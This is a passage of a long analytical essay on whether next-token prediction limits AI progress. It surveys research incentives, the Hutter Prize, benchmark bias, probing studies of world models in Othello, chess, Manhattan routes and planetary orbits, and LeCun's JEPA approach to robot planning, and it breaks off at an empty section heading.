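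Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, has offered prize money for compression since 2006. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* says the contest is motivated by the idea that compression ratios can be used to measure intelligence. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* presents measurability as the main attraction, because the contest reduces "the slippery concept of intelligence to hard file size numbers".

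Contestants must compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia so that it can be restored exactly. The score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it, so hiding the text inside the program gains nothing. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the record of 110.8 megabytes, or about 0.89 bits per character, in September 2024. Their total is only 5% smaller than the best result of 2019.

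*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calls the contest elegant but says it has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years. It attributes this to tight limits on memory and computing power and to the rule that counts the program's size toward the score. A model that is one terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text to offset its extra size. The contest uses one gigabyte, so it rules out the large models that have driven progress elsewhere. The essay proposes a contest to predict future edits to Wikipedia. Nobody could memorise these in advance, and predicting them would require some knowledge of how the world is changing.

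Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether a program that does better in the contest is more intelligent, and suspects that recent entries are overfitted to the contest's one file. The description of a later entry, *cmix-obias*, lists 15 optimisations that make the program run faster, which leaves time for a larger network. These optimisations are skilled engineering, but they don't look much like progress towards general intelligence.

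The response to the Hutter Prize is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the streetlamp critique, in which researchers work on whatever is easy to measure. The prize offers cash for improving a score at least as clear as a language model's loss, but most AI researchers ignored it. They preferred a version of the same task that benefited from bigger computers and produced systems people could use.

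### Evidence that effort follows tractability

Hardware has influenced which ideas researchers pursue since long before language models. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks constantly multiply large matrices, and ordinary processors were bad at this. Meanwhile, most AI researchers worked on systems of logical rules, which suited the programming languages of the time, LISP and Prolog.

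Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, removed the obstacle in the 2000s. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the hardware lottery may now favour transformers over alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces a passage by repeatedly refining all of it. It also says the lottery speeds up progress by concentrating effort on what already works. However, transformers and text diffusion models both learn to predict text, so this example concerns a choice between two kinds of predictor. Cannell's point that graphics chips speed up training much more than the generation of new experience is more relevant to whether the field has neglected components other than prediction.

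Benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare their systems, have a similar influence. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that benchmarks penalise work whose value appears later. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it means a trait that evolved for one function and later served another, as when jaw bones became part of the mammalian ear. An idea can only find a second use if someone keeps working on it in the meantime. Lotfi and colleagues call the loss of such ideas an "exaptation tax".

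Lotfi and colleagues give several examples. In the late 1990s, support vector machines, a simpler method of classifying data, did better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the day, and the field switched to them. The LSTM, a neural network for sequences published in 1997, attracted few citations for years before it became the basis of voice assistants. Neural translation systems also existed by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until the 2010s. A new approach starts at a disadvantage because its rivals have had years of tuning, and a researcher has to recreate much of that work to make a fair comparison. They quote Benjamin Recht's description of machine learning as a process that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible and ignores those where it isn't". Hill climbing means improving a score in small steps.

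These examples support the claim that benchmarks delay good ideas, but they don't fit the criticism of prediction very well, because the neglected idea in each case was a neural network, and today's language models descend from those networks. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks eventually confirmed the value of neural translation. They admit that nobody can observe the discoveries researchers never made, and compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. Their main concern is research on making AI safe and aligned with human values, where people first have to agree on what success means. They would like conferences to rank papers by several standards, so that an original paper could be accepted without a record score.

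Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, apply the argument to present-day models. AI is very good at some difficult tasks and bad at some easy ones, and they attribute this to progress being concentrated where training data and tests are plentiful. By "cognitive dark matter" they mean brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Text records what people wrote but leaves out most of the thinking behind it. They list six neglected areas:

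- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking
- cognitive flexibility
- lifelong learning
- abductive reasoning, which means coming up with a new explanation for what one has observed
- social and common-sense reasoning
- emotional intelligence

One piece of evidence is a small experiment in which researchers asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a web application with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. They ran the request ten times per model. The models wrote competent code for the board but often chose impossible positions. In separate sessions, the coding tool Claude Code kept using its failing approach, although it could have checked the positions with a chess library it had already loaded. The researchers see this as a failure of metacognition and flexibility, and accept that newer models may not make the same mistake.

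Mineault and colleagues also used data from the evaluation group METR on how success rates fall as tasks get longer. People in the data completed half of the tasks that take about 90 minutes and about 20% of those that take 16 hours. A model that also completed half of the 90-minute tasks, and whose success rate fell at the rate typical of models since GPT-4, would complete only about 3% of the 16-hour tasks. The researchers suggest that this is because people are better at noticing and recovering from their errors. But models have become much more reliable overall. Mythos, an Anthropic model, completes half of the 16-hour tasks, compared with about 20% for people, so the missing abilities haven't stopped progress on long tasks.

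Researchers sorted 37 benchmarks from the launch documents of three models by the most advanced ability each one tests, using a published three-tier scheme. Nearly all fell in the middle tier, which includes planning and logical reasoning, and only two clearly reached the top tier. A survey of 21 large brain-imaging datasets found that most concerned vision and language, which AI already handles well.

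This result is partly circular because the scheme defines its top tier as abilities that AI research has rarely explored. The survey also suggests that benchmarks change as the field advances. In 2023, GPT-4's developers still tested it on several abilities from the lowest tier, but by 2025 companies had almost stopped testing those abilities separately.

Mineault and colleagues want to train models on evidence of how people think. They propose three kinds of data: hidden variables that psychologists infer from behaviour using models, records of things like eye movements and thinking aloud, and brain recordings made while people perform a task. In small studies, training audio and video models on brain activity has already improved them. Mineault and colleagues suggest first collecting about 500 hours of data to test whether the method works before anyone pays for more.

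Their list involves prediction, search and evaluation without singling one out. Metacognition is largely evaluating one's own work, abductive reasoning requires searching for explanations, and common sense depends on predicting what people and objects will do. They also propose keeping the current training methods, including prediction, and supplying better data.

### How a field drifts towards easy problems

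John Wentworth describes two mechanisms in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He was writing about alignment research, but both could operate elsewhere.

The first mechanism is selection. Two hypothetical newcomers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice's is hard, and she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, so she leaves for another kind of work. Bob's is easier and gives him small results, so he carries on. Funders keep paying him because they can see he is making progress, even though the value of his work is hard to measure. This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest.

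The second mechanism is turning away from hard problems. Carol begins to understand one, doesn't see how to start on it in the first few seconds, and goes back to something easier. She then justifies this, for example by saying that a simplified version will still be useful. Wentworth thinks arguing against her justification won't help much, because she will find another.

The same thing could happen with prediction. A student can publish a 1% reduction in a model's loss, but may have nothing to show after a year of trying to define a good research idea. But Wentworth offers no data on how often either mechanism operates, and he assumes that alignment researchers mostly work on the wrong problems. He also notes that under the selection mechanism the easy problems might be the right ones.

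### How closely log-loss tracks ability

The case against prediction would be stronger if a lower loss did little to improve the abilities people care about. An extremely low loss would require great ability. For example, a model has to follow the argument of a mathematical proof to predict its last lines. But nobody knows what loss a model would need to do original work in neuroscience, and a moderate reduction in loss could come from almost anything.

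Part of the problem is that the loss is an average. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that it gives every token equal weight, although some tokens matter much more for a particular ability. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on correct arithmetic, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 bits to 1. This lowers its average loss by only 0.004 bits. A model that learned nothing about arithmetic but lowered its loss on every token by 0.01 bits would get a better score.

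*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed data on 46 tasks and found that performance on only 18 of them improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance was erratic, didn't change, jumped suddenly or got worse. The relationship also depended on the text used to measure the loss. On one question-answering test, models trained on one collection of text seemed to perform better for a given loss when the loss was measured on web pages, but models trained on another seemed better when it was measured on computer code.

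Even so, they write that loss correlates with performance "to a surprising degree". The correlation is strongest among models trained on the same data. The 2026 study by Lourie and colleagues relies on an earlier finding that such models have about the same abilities at the same loss, even when they differ in size or design. Results on individual tasks can still be erratic, because the ability that two models share at each level of loss can rise and fall as the loss declines.

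Later training also weakens the link between loss and performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training a model to follow instructions, or to give answers people prefer, can change its performance substantially without more pretraining. Loss is therefore useful for improving one model on fixed data, but it is a much poorer guide to how far a finished system is from doing a particular job.

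### Reasons to work on what is tractable

It may be sensible for a researcher to choose a tractable problem. If one problem is twice as important as another but offers a tenth of the chance of progress, the less important one is the better choice. A clear measure also lets thousands of people compare methods and build on small improvements. An easy task can also be a good stand-in for harder ones. For example, methods that did well on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, usually also helped systems detect and outline objects.

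The focus on prediction also succeeded. Lotfi and colleagues count GPT-4 among the successes of a field organised around benchmarks, but question how much the benchmarks contributed. They argue that the field could use benchmarks to select neural networks only because a few researchers had kept working on them through decades when they were unfashionable. This is a good argument for funding unfashionable work, but it doesn't show that pursuing prediction was a mistake.

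Next-token prediction also had to overcome scepticism, including the old objections to neural networks that a reader recalled in reply to Wentworth. According to another comment, many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and hardly anyone noticed the first major paper on scaling laws for language models when it appeared, because making models bigger didn't seem original. If so, many researchers initially avoided an easy and measurable route because it looked too simple.

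Wentworth replied that he was complaining about which work becomes most successful, not about how much of it is poor. He suggested asking whether a piece of work would still be relevant after someone had solved the rest of the problem. Next-token prediction does fairly well on this test so far, because companies still start with a pretrained language model when they add reinforcement learning.

LeCun's career also complicates the claim that research followed what was easy to measure. He had worked on predicting video for at least ten years, because he believed a system that could do this would understand how the world works, and he wasn't particularly interested in language. In his conversation with Manyika, he says he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text, while video turned out to be much harder. Although he had long argued for learning by prediction,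 he didn't expect its main success to be in language. Researchers knew next-token prediction was easy to score, but they still had to discover how much a model could learn from it.

### What a bias in effort can reveal

Researchers seem to favour problems on which they can show progress, though the evidence is mostly historical examples and plausible mechanisms. This makes slow progress elsewhere harder to interpret. If a hundred teams work on prediction and two work on evaluation, prediction will probably advance faster even if evaluation matters more. The weak results of neural networks in the 1990s seemed to count against the whole approach, but they were partly due to the limits of the processors available. Disappointing attempts to add search or evaluation to language models may have similarly fixable causes.

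But we can't tell what AI lacks from the fact that research has favoured prediction. Researchers have also paid less attention to search, evaluation and all six of Mineault's areas, and some critics say they have neglected the reward functions that drive learning in the brain. At most one of these can be the main bottleneck on a given task. The bias can also shift from prediction to other abilities that are easy to check. Sutskever suspects that companies now design their reinforcement learning tasks with published tests in mind, which would favour such abilities.

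Some neglected ideas may also not have been worth pursuing. Hooker describes capsule networks, a computer vision design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips, so developing them was impractical for most researchers. She acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and capsule networks might have performed worse than ordinary networks anyway.

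## Othello, Manhattan and planetary orbits: what predictors learn about the world

Even if researchers chose next-token prediction because it was convenient, it might still produce the world models that some of them say AI lacks. A network could predict text well by representing what the text describes, or by storing a huge number of surface patterns. These are hard to tell apart in ordinary language, because nobody can write down the exact state of the world behind a news story. Researchers therefore train small language models on games, maps and simulated planets, where a program can compute the true state. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for this use.

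### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token named the square where a player had put a disc. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

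The model had not simply memorised games. The team trained another copy without any games that open on square C5, a quarter of all possible games. The new copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then used a probe to test whether the network represented the board. A probe is a small, separate classifier that predicts some variable from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. Here the variable was whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so the probe was not working out the board by itself.

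A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, the team changed the activations until the probe reported a different board, then let the network finish its prediction. In each of 1,000 positions they flipped one disc and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the intervention. The method also worked in 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, so they could not have appeared in the network's training data.

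These probes were small neural networks. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered why. Othello-GPT doesn't mainly represent discs as black or white, but as belonging to the current player or the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for black, white and empty. The researchers could then edit the board by simple addition:

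$$x' = x + \alpha\,p$$

Here *x* is the list of activations at one layer, *p* is the probe's direction for a label such as "mine" on a particular square, and α sets the strength of the edit. Flipping discs this way left an average of 0.10 errors per position.

However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest that it has simpler rules for endgames, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing its internal representation of the board still changed its endgame predictions, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

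### A chess model trained on human games

The same techniques worked poorly on a version of Othello-GPT trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that this dataset of roughly 130,000 games was too small. He trained a 50-million-parameter network on 16 million human chess games to predict the written record one character at a time. Its moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and it won 64% of its games against the weakest level of Stockfish, which he puts at about 1300 Elo. A linear probe identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% on an untrained network.

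Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the network's internal board, leaving the written record of moves unchanged. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on a board lacking that piece, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. With the edit, 92% were legal. The edit also made other pieces on the internal board less distinct.

Karvonen's network also estimated how strong the players were, which helped it predict their moves because weaker players choose worse ones. In games that started with 20 random moves, the network won only 16.7% of the time against Stockfish. When Karvonen added a vector for high skill to its activations, it won 43.2%. He suggests that random openings look like the work of weak players, so the network predicts weak play. If so, it won fewer games because it was trained to predict likely moves, even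 bad ones, and not because its model of chess was poor.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the Othello experiment to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. By then there was good evidence that a predictor can learn to represent the state of a simple world and use that representation, but the evidence did not show how complete or reliable the representation was.

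### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes under varying traffic, and one from random walks.

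All three networks seemed to have learned the map. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and a probe recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. For new pairs of starting points and destinations, they produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

The researchers then applied a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, they can continue in the same ways. The "same-place score" in this table measures how consistently a network allowed the same continuations after such pairs of routes. The last three columns give the percentage of routes that were valid when random detours replaced some of the network's turns.

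| Training routes | Number of routes | Same-place score | No detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 31 million | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged a little under 40 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about two-thirds of such routes would have no detour. The first network completed 69%, so a single detour probably made it fail most of the time.

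Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they drew a second map from correct routes with random mistakes inserted at the network's own error rate. That map was much closer to Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just isolated mistakes.

### Low error in familiar conditions

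A network can be right about nearly every turn and still be wrong about the map. Vafa and colleagues explain this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A network that has no information about the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

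They also proved that a network has fully recovered the rules of such a world if and only if it allows exactly the valid next tokens in every possible state. But a network that is nearly always right may still be far from recovering the rules, because its errors can all fall in situations that the test data rarely contain. Log-loss has the same weakness. It is an average, so a rare mistake barely affects it, even if a road closure would make that mistake matter constantly.

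"Prediction is solved" and "world models are missing" can therefore both be true of the same system. The network trained on shortest routes predicts almost perfectly in conditions like those it was trained on, but fails when they change. Whether the lack of an accurate map is the bottleneck also depends on the conditions. A perfect map could raise the network's success rate by only one percentage point on ordinary routes, but by up to 92 points with detours at 10% of turns.

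Some of those 92 points may come from poor planning rather than errors in the map, since a driver who leaves the planned route also has to find a new one. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reran the Manhattan test with start and destination pairs that required planning no further ahead than the training routes did, so that mistakes would more likely reflect the map.

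### Planetary orbits

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits very accurately as ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived those orbits from a law of gravity that also explains much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For orbits in our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the model predicted the rest poorly.

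Next they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a symbolic regression program, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula in each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. The program found Newton's law every time when it was applied to a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

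This comparison was somewhat unfair because the network saw only positions, while the comparison model received the planet's mass directly. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but when the planet is much lighter than its sun, that mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the positions contain very little information about it. Acceleration would be a better target because the planet's mass cancels out. The result still shows that the network predicted orbits extremely well without learning a usable law of force, but it may exaggerate how badly the network had misunderstood gravity.

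Vafa and colleagues mention that another team did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbital data, by building his laws of motion into a network's design. A learner that starts with the right assumptions can therefore find the law from the orbits.

### Rules of thumb or a coherent model

One interpretation of these failures is that predictors learn a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that each work in some situations, instead of one model that works in all of them. Vafa and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found computations of this kind inside networks, one in Othello-GPT and one in a model doing arithmetic.

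Their own Othello experiment supports this. They took networks that had learned to predict moves and retrained them to predict the board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true boards. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board to find the next move, as the researchers put it. This is compatible with Li's and Nanda's results, because a collection of rules can compute most squares correctly, and editing the rules' output can still change the next prediction.

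Defenders of prediction reply that these networks were small and that more data and scale would produce coherent models. Some evidence supports this. Karvonen succeeded with human games once he had 120 times as many, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* found that deeper networks did much better in Manhattan, although wider ones hardly improved. But in Vafa's experiment, the network trained on varying traffic had ten times as many routes as the first network and about 17 times as many parameters, and it handled detours no better. Training on random walks helped much more, probably because they included the kinds of wrong turn that shortest routes leave out. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast with Othello-GPT, which passed their tests when trained on random games but failed when trained on championship games. The random datasets were also larger, so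 neither comparison isolates the effect of variety.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested chess networks by looking for the worst case. They call a model sound if it never produces an illegal move after any legal sequence of moves. Their program played White against a network and chose the legal moves that led the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of their 24 networks was sound.

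When Balogh and Jelasity increased the training data from 500,000 random games to 10 million, an opponent who moved at random provoked an illegal move in 67% of games instead of 95%. The deliberate attack still succeeded in 97% of games, down from nearly 100%. More data made ordinary errors rarer, but an opponent could still easily find positions where the network failed. They also tried teaching the rules more directly, by training networks to give equal probability to every legal move. Most of these networks were easier to trick into illegal moves.

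Balogh and Jelasity also questioned the evidence from probes. Another of their attacks chose the moves that made a probe's reading of the board least accurate. It usually did worse than random moves against networks trained on random games by next-token prediction, and they concluded that the board states found by probes play no causal role in most of their models. This seems to contradict Karvonen's interventions, possibly because Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, while the board was clearest at layer 12 of 16 in Karvonen's network. The last layers may mostly represent the choice of move.

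Training a network to act well may do even less to make it keep a full world model. Balogh and Jelasity point out that a network trained on strong games can't distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, since both are missing from its data. Reinforcement learning could go further, because it only rewards a network for information that changes its choice of action. The network can treat two situations as one if they call for the same action, so it might lose distinctions it learned in pretraining. MuZero allows this by design, since its hidden state doesn't have to reproduce the board. The argument is weaker for an agent with many different goals. A driver who may have to go anywhere in a city, with any street closed, needs to remember much more of it than one who always follows the same route. There is a theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model.

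### Chess-playing chatbots in 2026

Chatbots have read far more about chess than any person could, so illegal moves are a useful check on whether they track the board. Their play has improved quickly. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 earlier models, and none beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at an amateur level. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports a large improvement in chess from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.

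*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had leading models of February 2026 play 40 games against each other. Before every move, each model received the current position and all earlier moves in text, so it didn't have to remember where the pieces were. It had to work out the legal moves itself, and it lost the game after four illegal attempts in a row. On a scale where the weakest model has a rating of 0, Gemini 3 Pro came first with 1325, while GPT-5.2 had 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 236.

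*ChessBench* (2026) measures legality more directly with a "coherence" score, the fraction of moves that are legal multiplied by the fraction of games with no illegal move. These were the leading scores in July 2026, with each model's Elo rating where it was among the top five:

| Model | Coherence | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | 1029 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 1119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 | 1149 |
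| Claude Fable 5 | 0.764 | not in the top five |
| o3 | 0.716 | not in the top five |

GPT-5.4's score of 0.915 means that at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. Karvonen's small network, which has 50 million parameters and was trained only on records of chess games, would score about 0.92 in games of 40 moves if its errors were independent. That is about the same as the best chatbot in the table, although the conditions differ.

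The blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) includes a summary of these results in which Claude attributes the chatbots' weak play to their failure to keep track of the board. The main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. This shows that working out the legal moves was a major obstacle. But with a correct list, the model only had to copy an entry, and 27% of its moves were still illegal, so something else was also going wrong. The ratings don't fit the explanation well either. GPT-5.4 had the best coherence but a lower rating than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made illegal moves more often, so choosing good moves must also matter.

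A more direct test is to have a model write out the whole board, which separates tracking the board from knowing the rules and from choosing a move. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) applies this test to different network designs, using 10 million games, and describes an earlier benchmark that applies it to existing chatbots.

ChessBench's July scores predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, so it is unclear whether the newest models still make illegal moves. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes an enthusiast's experiment in which Astra finished Portal, a puzzle game set in three-dimensional rooms, using 3,336 tool calls. Astra had to map the rooms and plan sequences of moves through them, which would be difficult without some usable model of the game. However, the game paused while Astra was thinking, and Astra received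 screenshots and the character's position during these pauses, so it could correct mistakes about the room before acting again.

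## Robots and the physical world: joint-embedding models and learned simulators

If prediction is the main capability AI lacks in any field, that field is probably robotics. Portal stood still while Astra was thinking, but the physical world keeps changing while a robot plans, and a robot that knocks a glass off a table can't undo it. Robots also have nothing like the rules AlphaZero used to determine which position would follow each move.

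### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun makes the best-known version of this case. He left Meta in November 2025 and soon founded AMI Labs to build world models, naming it after his term "advanced machine intelligence". According to Tech Times, the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and plans to start with healthcare, robotics and industrial automation. Its chief executive expected it to take about a year to develop something usable in real products.

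In one of his arguments, LeCun compares a child's experience with a language model's training text. He estimated in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, which comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes. A large language model of the time trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person some 170,000 years to read. The child has therefore received about 50 times as much data in four years.

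This comparison measures bytes rather than information. Most of what reaches the eye is nearly identical to what reached it a moment earlier, while text condenses what people found worth writing down. Blind children also learn how objects behave, by touching and moving them, so a huge volume of visual data can't be essential. The weaker claim that text leaves out some everyday physical knowledge still seems right, because people rarely write down what everyone already knows, such as what happens when a wet cup slips.

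LeCun also points to the lack of domestic robots. Language models can pass the bar exam, but no robot can learn to clear a table and load the dishwasher as quickly as a ten-year-old. He infers that these systems don't understand the physical world. This is some evidence for his view, but the robots might equally lack sensitive fingers, cheap and reliable arms, or a good way to plan.

LeCun criticizes LLMs over search as well as prediction, although people usually remember only the part about world models. In his conversation with Manyika, he says that a system with a world model can work out which actions would lead to a desired outcome, even in a new situation. He objects that "there's no search in a pure LLM", and calls generating many answers and picking the best a very primitive form of search. He thinks the search should take place in an abstract space instead of in words.

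### The 2022 architecture

LeCun (2022) presented a design for such an agent in a colloquium talk. It has six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts future states.
- The cost module measures how bad a state is, as a kind of discomfort. Part of it is built in, and a trainable critic estimates the costs still to come.
- The actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost.
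- Short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains how planning works in this design. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the results, and the cost module scores them. Because the cost module is differentiable, the system can calculate how a small change to each action would change the cost, and adjust the actions to lower it. It then carries out the first action and plans again.

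LeCun's architecture needs a world model to predict, an actor to search and a cost module to evaluate. Critics question whether anyone knows how to write a suitable built-in cost. LeCun expects most of the learning to happen in the world model because prediction provides the most feedback. He estimates that a reward occasionally supplies a few bits and a human label 10 to 10,000 bits, while predicting video supplies millions of bits per example.

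### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Given a video of a car on a tree-lined road, a network can predict where the car will be in a second, but it can't predict many other details, such as the position of each leaf. A network that must predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on the leaves. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which turns the video into a more abstract representation (a list of numbers) and makes its predictions there. He compares this to the gas law, which relates pressure to temperature without tracking any single molecule.

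Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained the most prominent model of this kind. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program takes a video clip *y* and removes patches from it to make an incomplete clip *x*.
2. A network called the encoder, *E*, turns *x* into a representation.
3. A second network, the predictor *P*, receives this representation and the locations Δ of the missing patches. It predicts the representation of what is missing.
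4. A separate copy of the encoder, *Ē*, processes the complete clip and supplies the right answer.
5. Training adjusts *E* and *P* to reduce the difference between the prediction and the answer:

$$\lVert P(\Delta,E(x))-\mathrm{sg}(\bar E(y))\rVert_1$$

The vertical bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The loss contains no pixels, so the encoder can leave out the leaves.

This freedom creates a problem known as collapse. If the encoder produced the same numbers for every video, the predictor would always be right and the loss would be zero, but the system would have learned nothing. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by setting the weights of *Ē* to a slow-moving average of the weights of *E*. Training doesn't adjust *Ē* directly, which is what the label "sg" ("stop gradient") means, so the system can't easily lower its loss by making the answers simpler.

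A newer method, LeJEPA, prevents collapse more explicitly. It requires the representations of many inputs to form a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with the same spread in every direction. An encoder that always gave the same output would break this rule because its representations would have no spread. *LeWorldModel* (2026) applies the rule to a small world model with 15 million parameters, which can plan up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks.

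### V-JEPA 2 on robot arms

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2's encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. These videos have no record of the actions taken, so the team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, along with the position of the arm's hand in each frame. The recordings included failed attempts and weren't labeled by task or by whether the robot succeeded.

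To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns this into a representation *z*₉, and does the same for the current camera image, giving *z*ₖ. The planner then looks for actions *a*₁ to *a*ₜ that minimise

$$\lVert P(a_1,\ldots,a_t;\,s_k,z_k)-z_g\rVert_1$$

where *s*ₖ is the position of the robot's hand and the goal representation appears as *z* with the subscript *g*. In other words, it wants the predicted result to resemble the photograph. The planner samples 800 candidate actions, keeps those with the best predicted results, and samples new candidates around them. After ten rounds it performs the chosen action, takes a new picture and starts again. Each action takes about 16 seconds to plan.

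The team compared this system with two others. Octo is a policy that learned to imitate human operators, without a separate world model or planner. Cosmos is a model that generates video, which the team adapted to the same robot and planning method. These are the success rates in one of two laboratories, with ten attempts per task:

| Task | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
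| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2 did better than its rivals in surroundings that were new to it, as neither laboratory's robot appeared in the training data. But ten attempts is a small sample, and the comparison with Cosmos doesn't separate prediction from search. Cosmos took four minutes to plan an action, even though it considered only 80 candidates per round to V-JEPA 2's 800. V-JEPA 2 may have won because it predicted better, because it considered ten times as many candidates, or both.

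People also did part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three photographs, showing the object in the robot's grip, then near its destination, then in place, and set how many steps the robot spent on each. Assran and colleagues say their system struggles with longer plans because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. A better world model would help with the first problem but not the second.

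The world model was also sensitive to the camera's position, because it had to infer from the image which way the robot's hand would move. The researchers manually tried several positions before finding one that worked well.

### When LeJEPA recovers the hidden state

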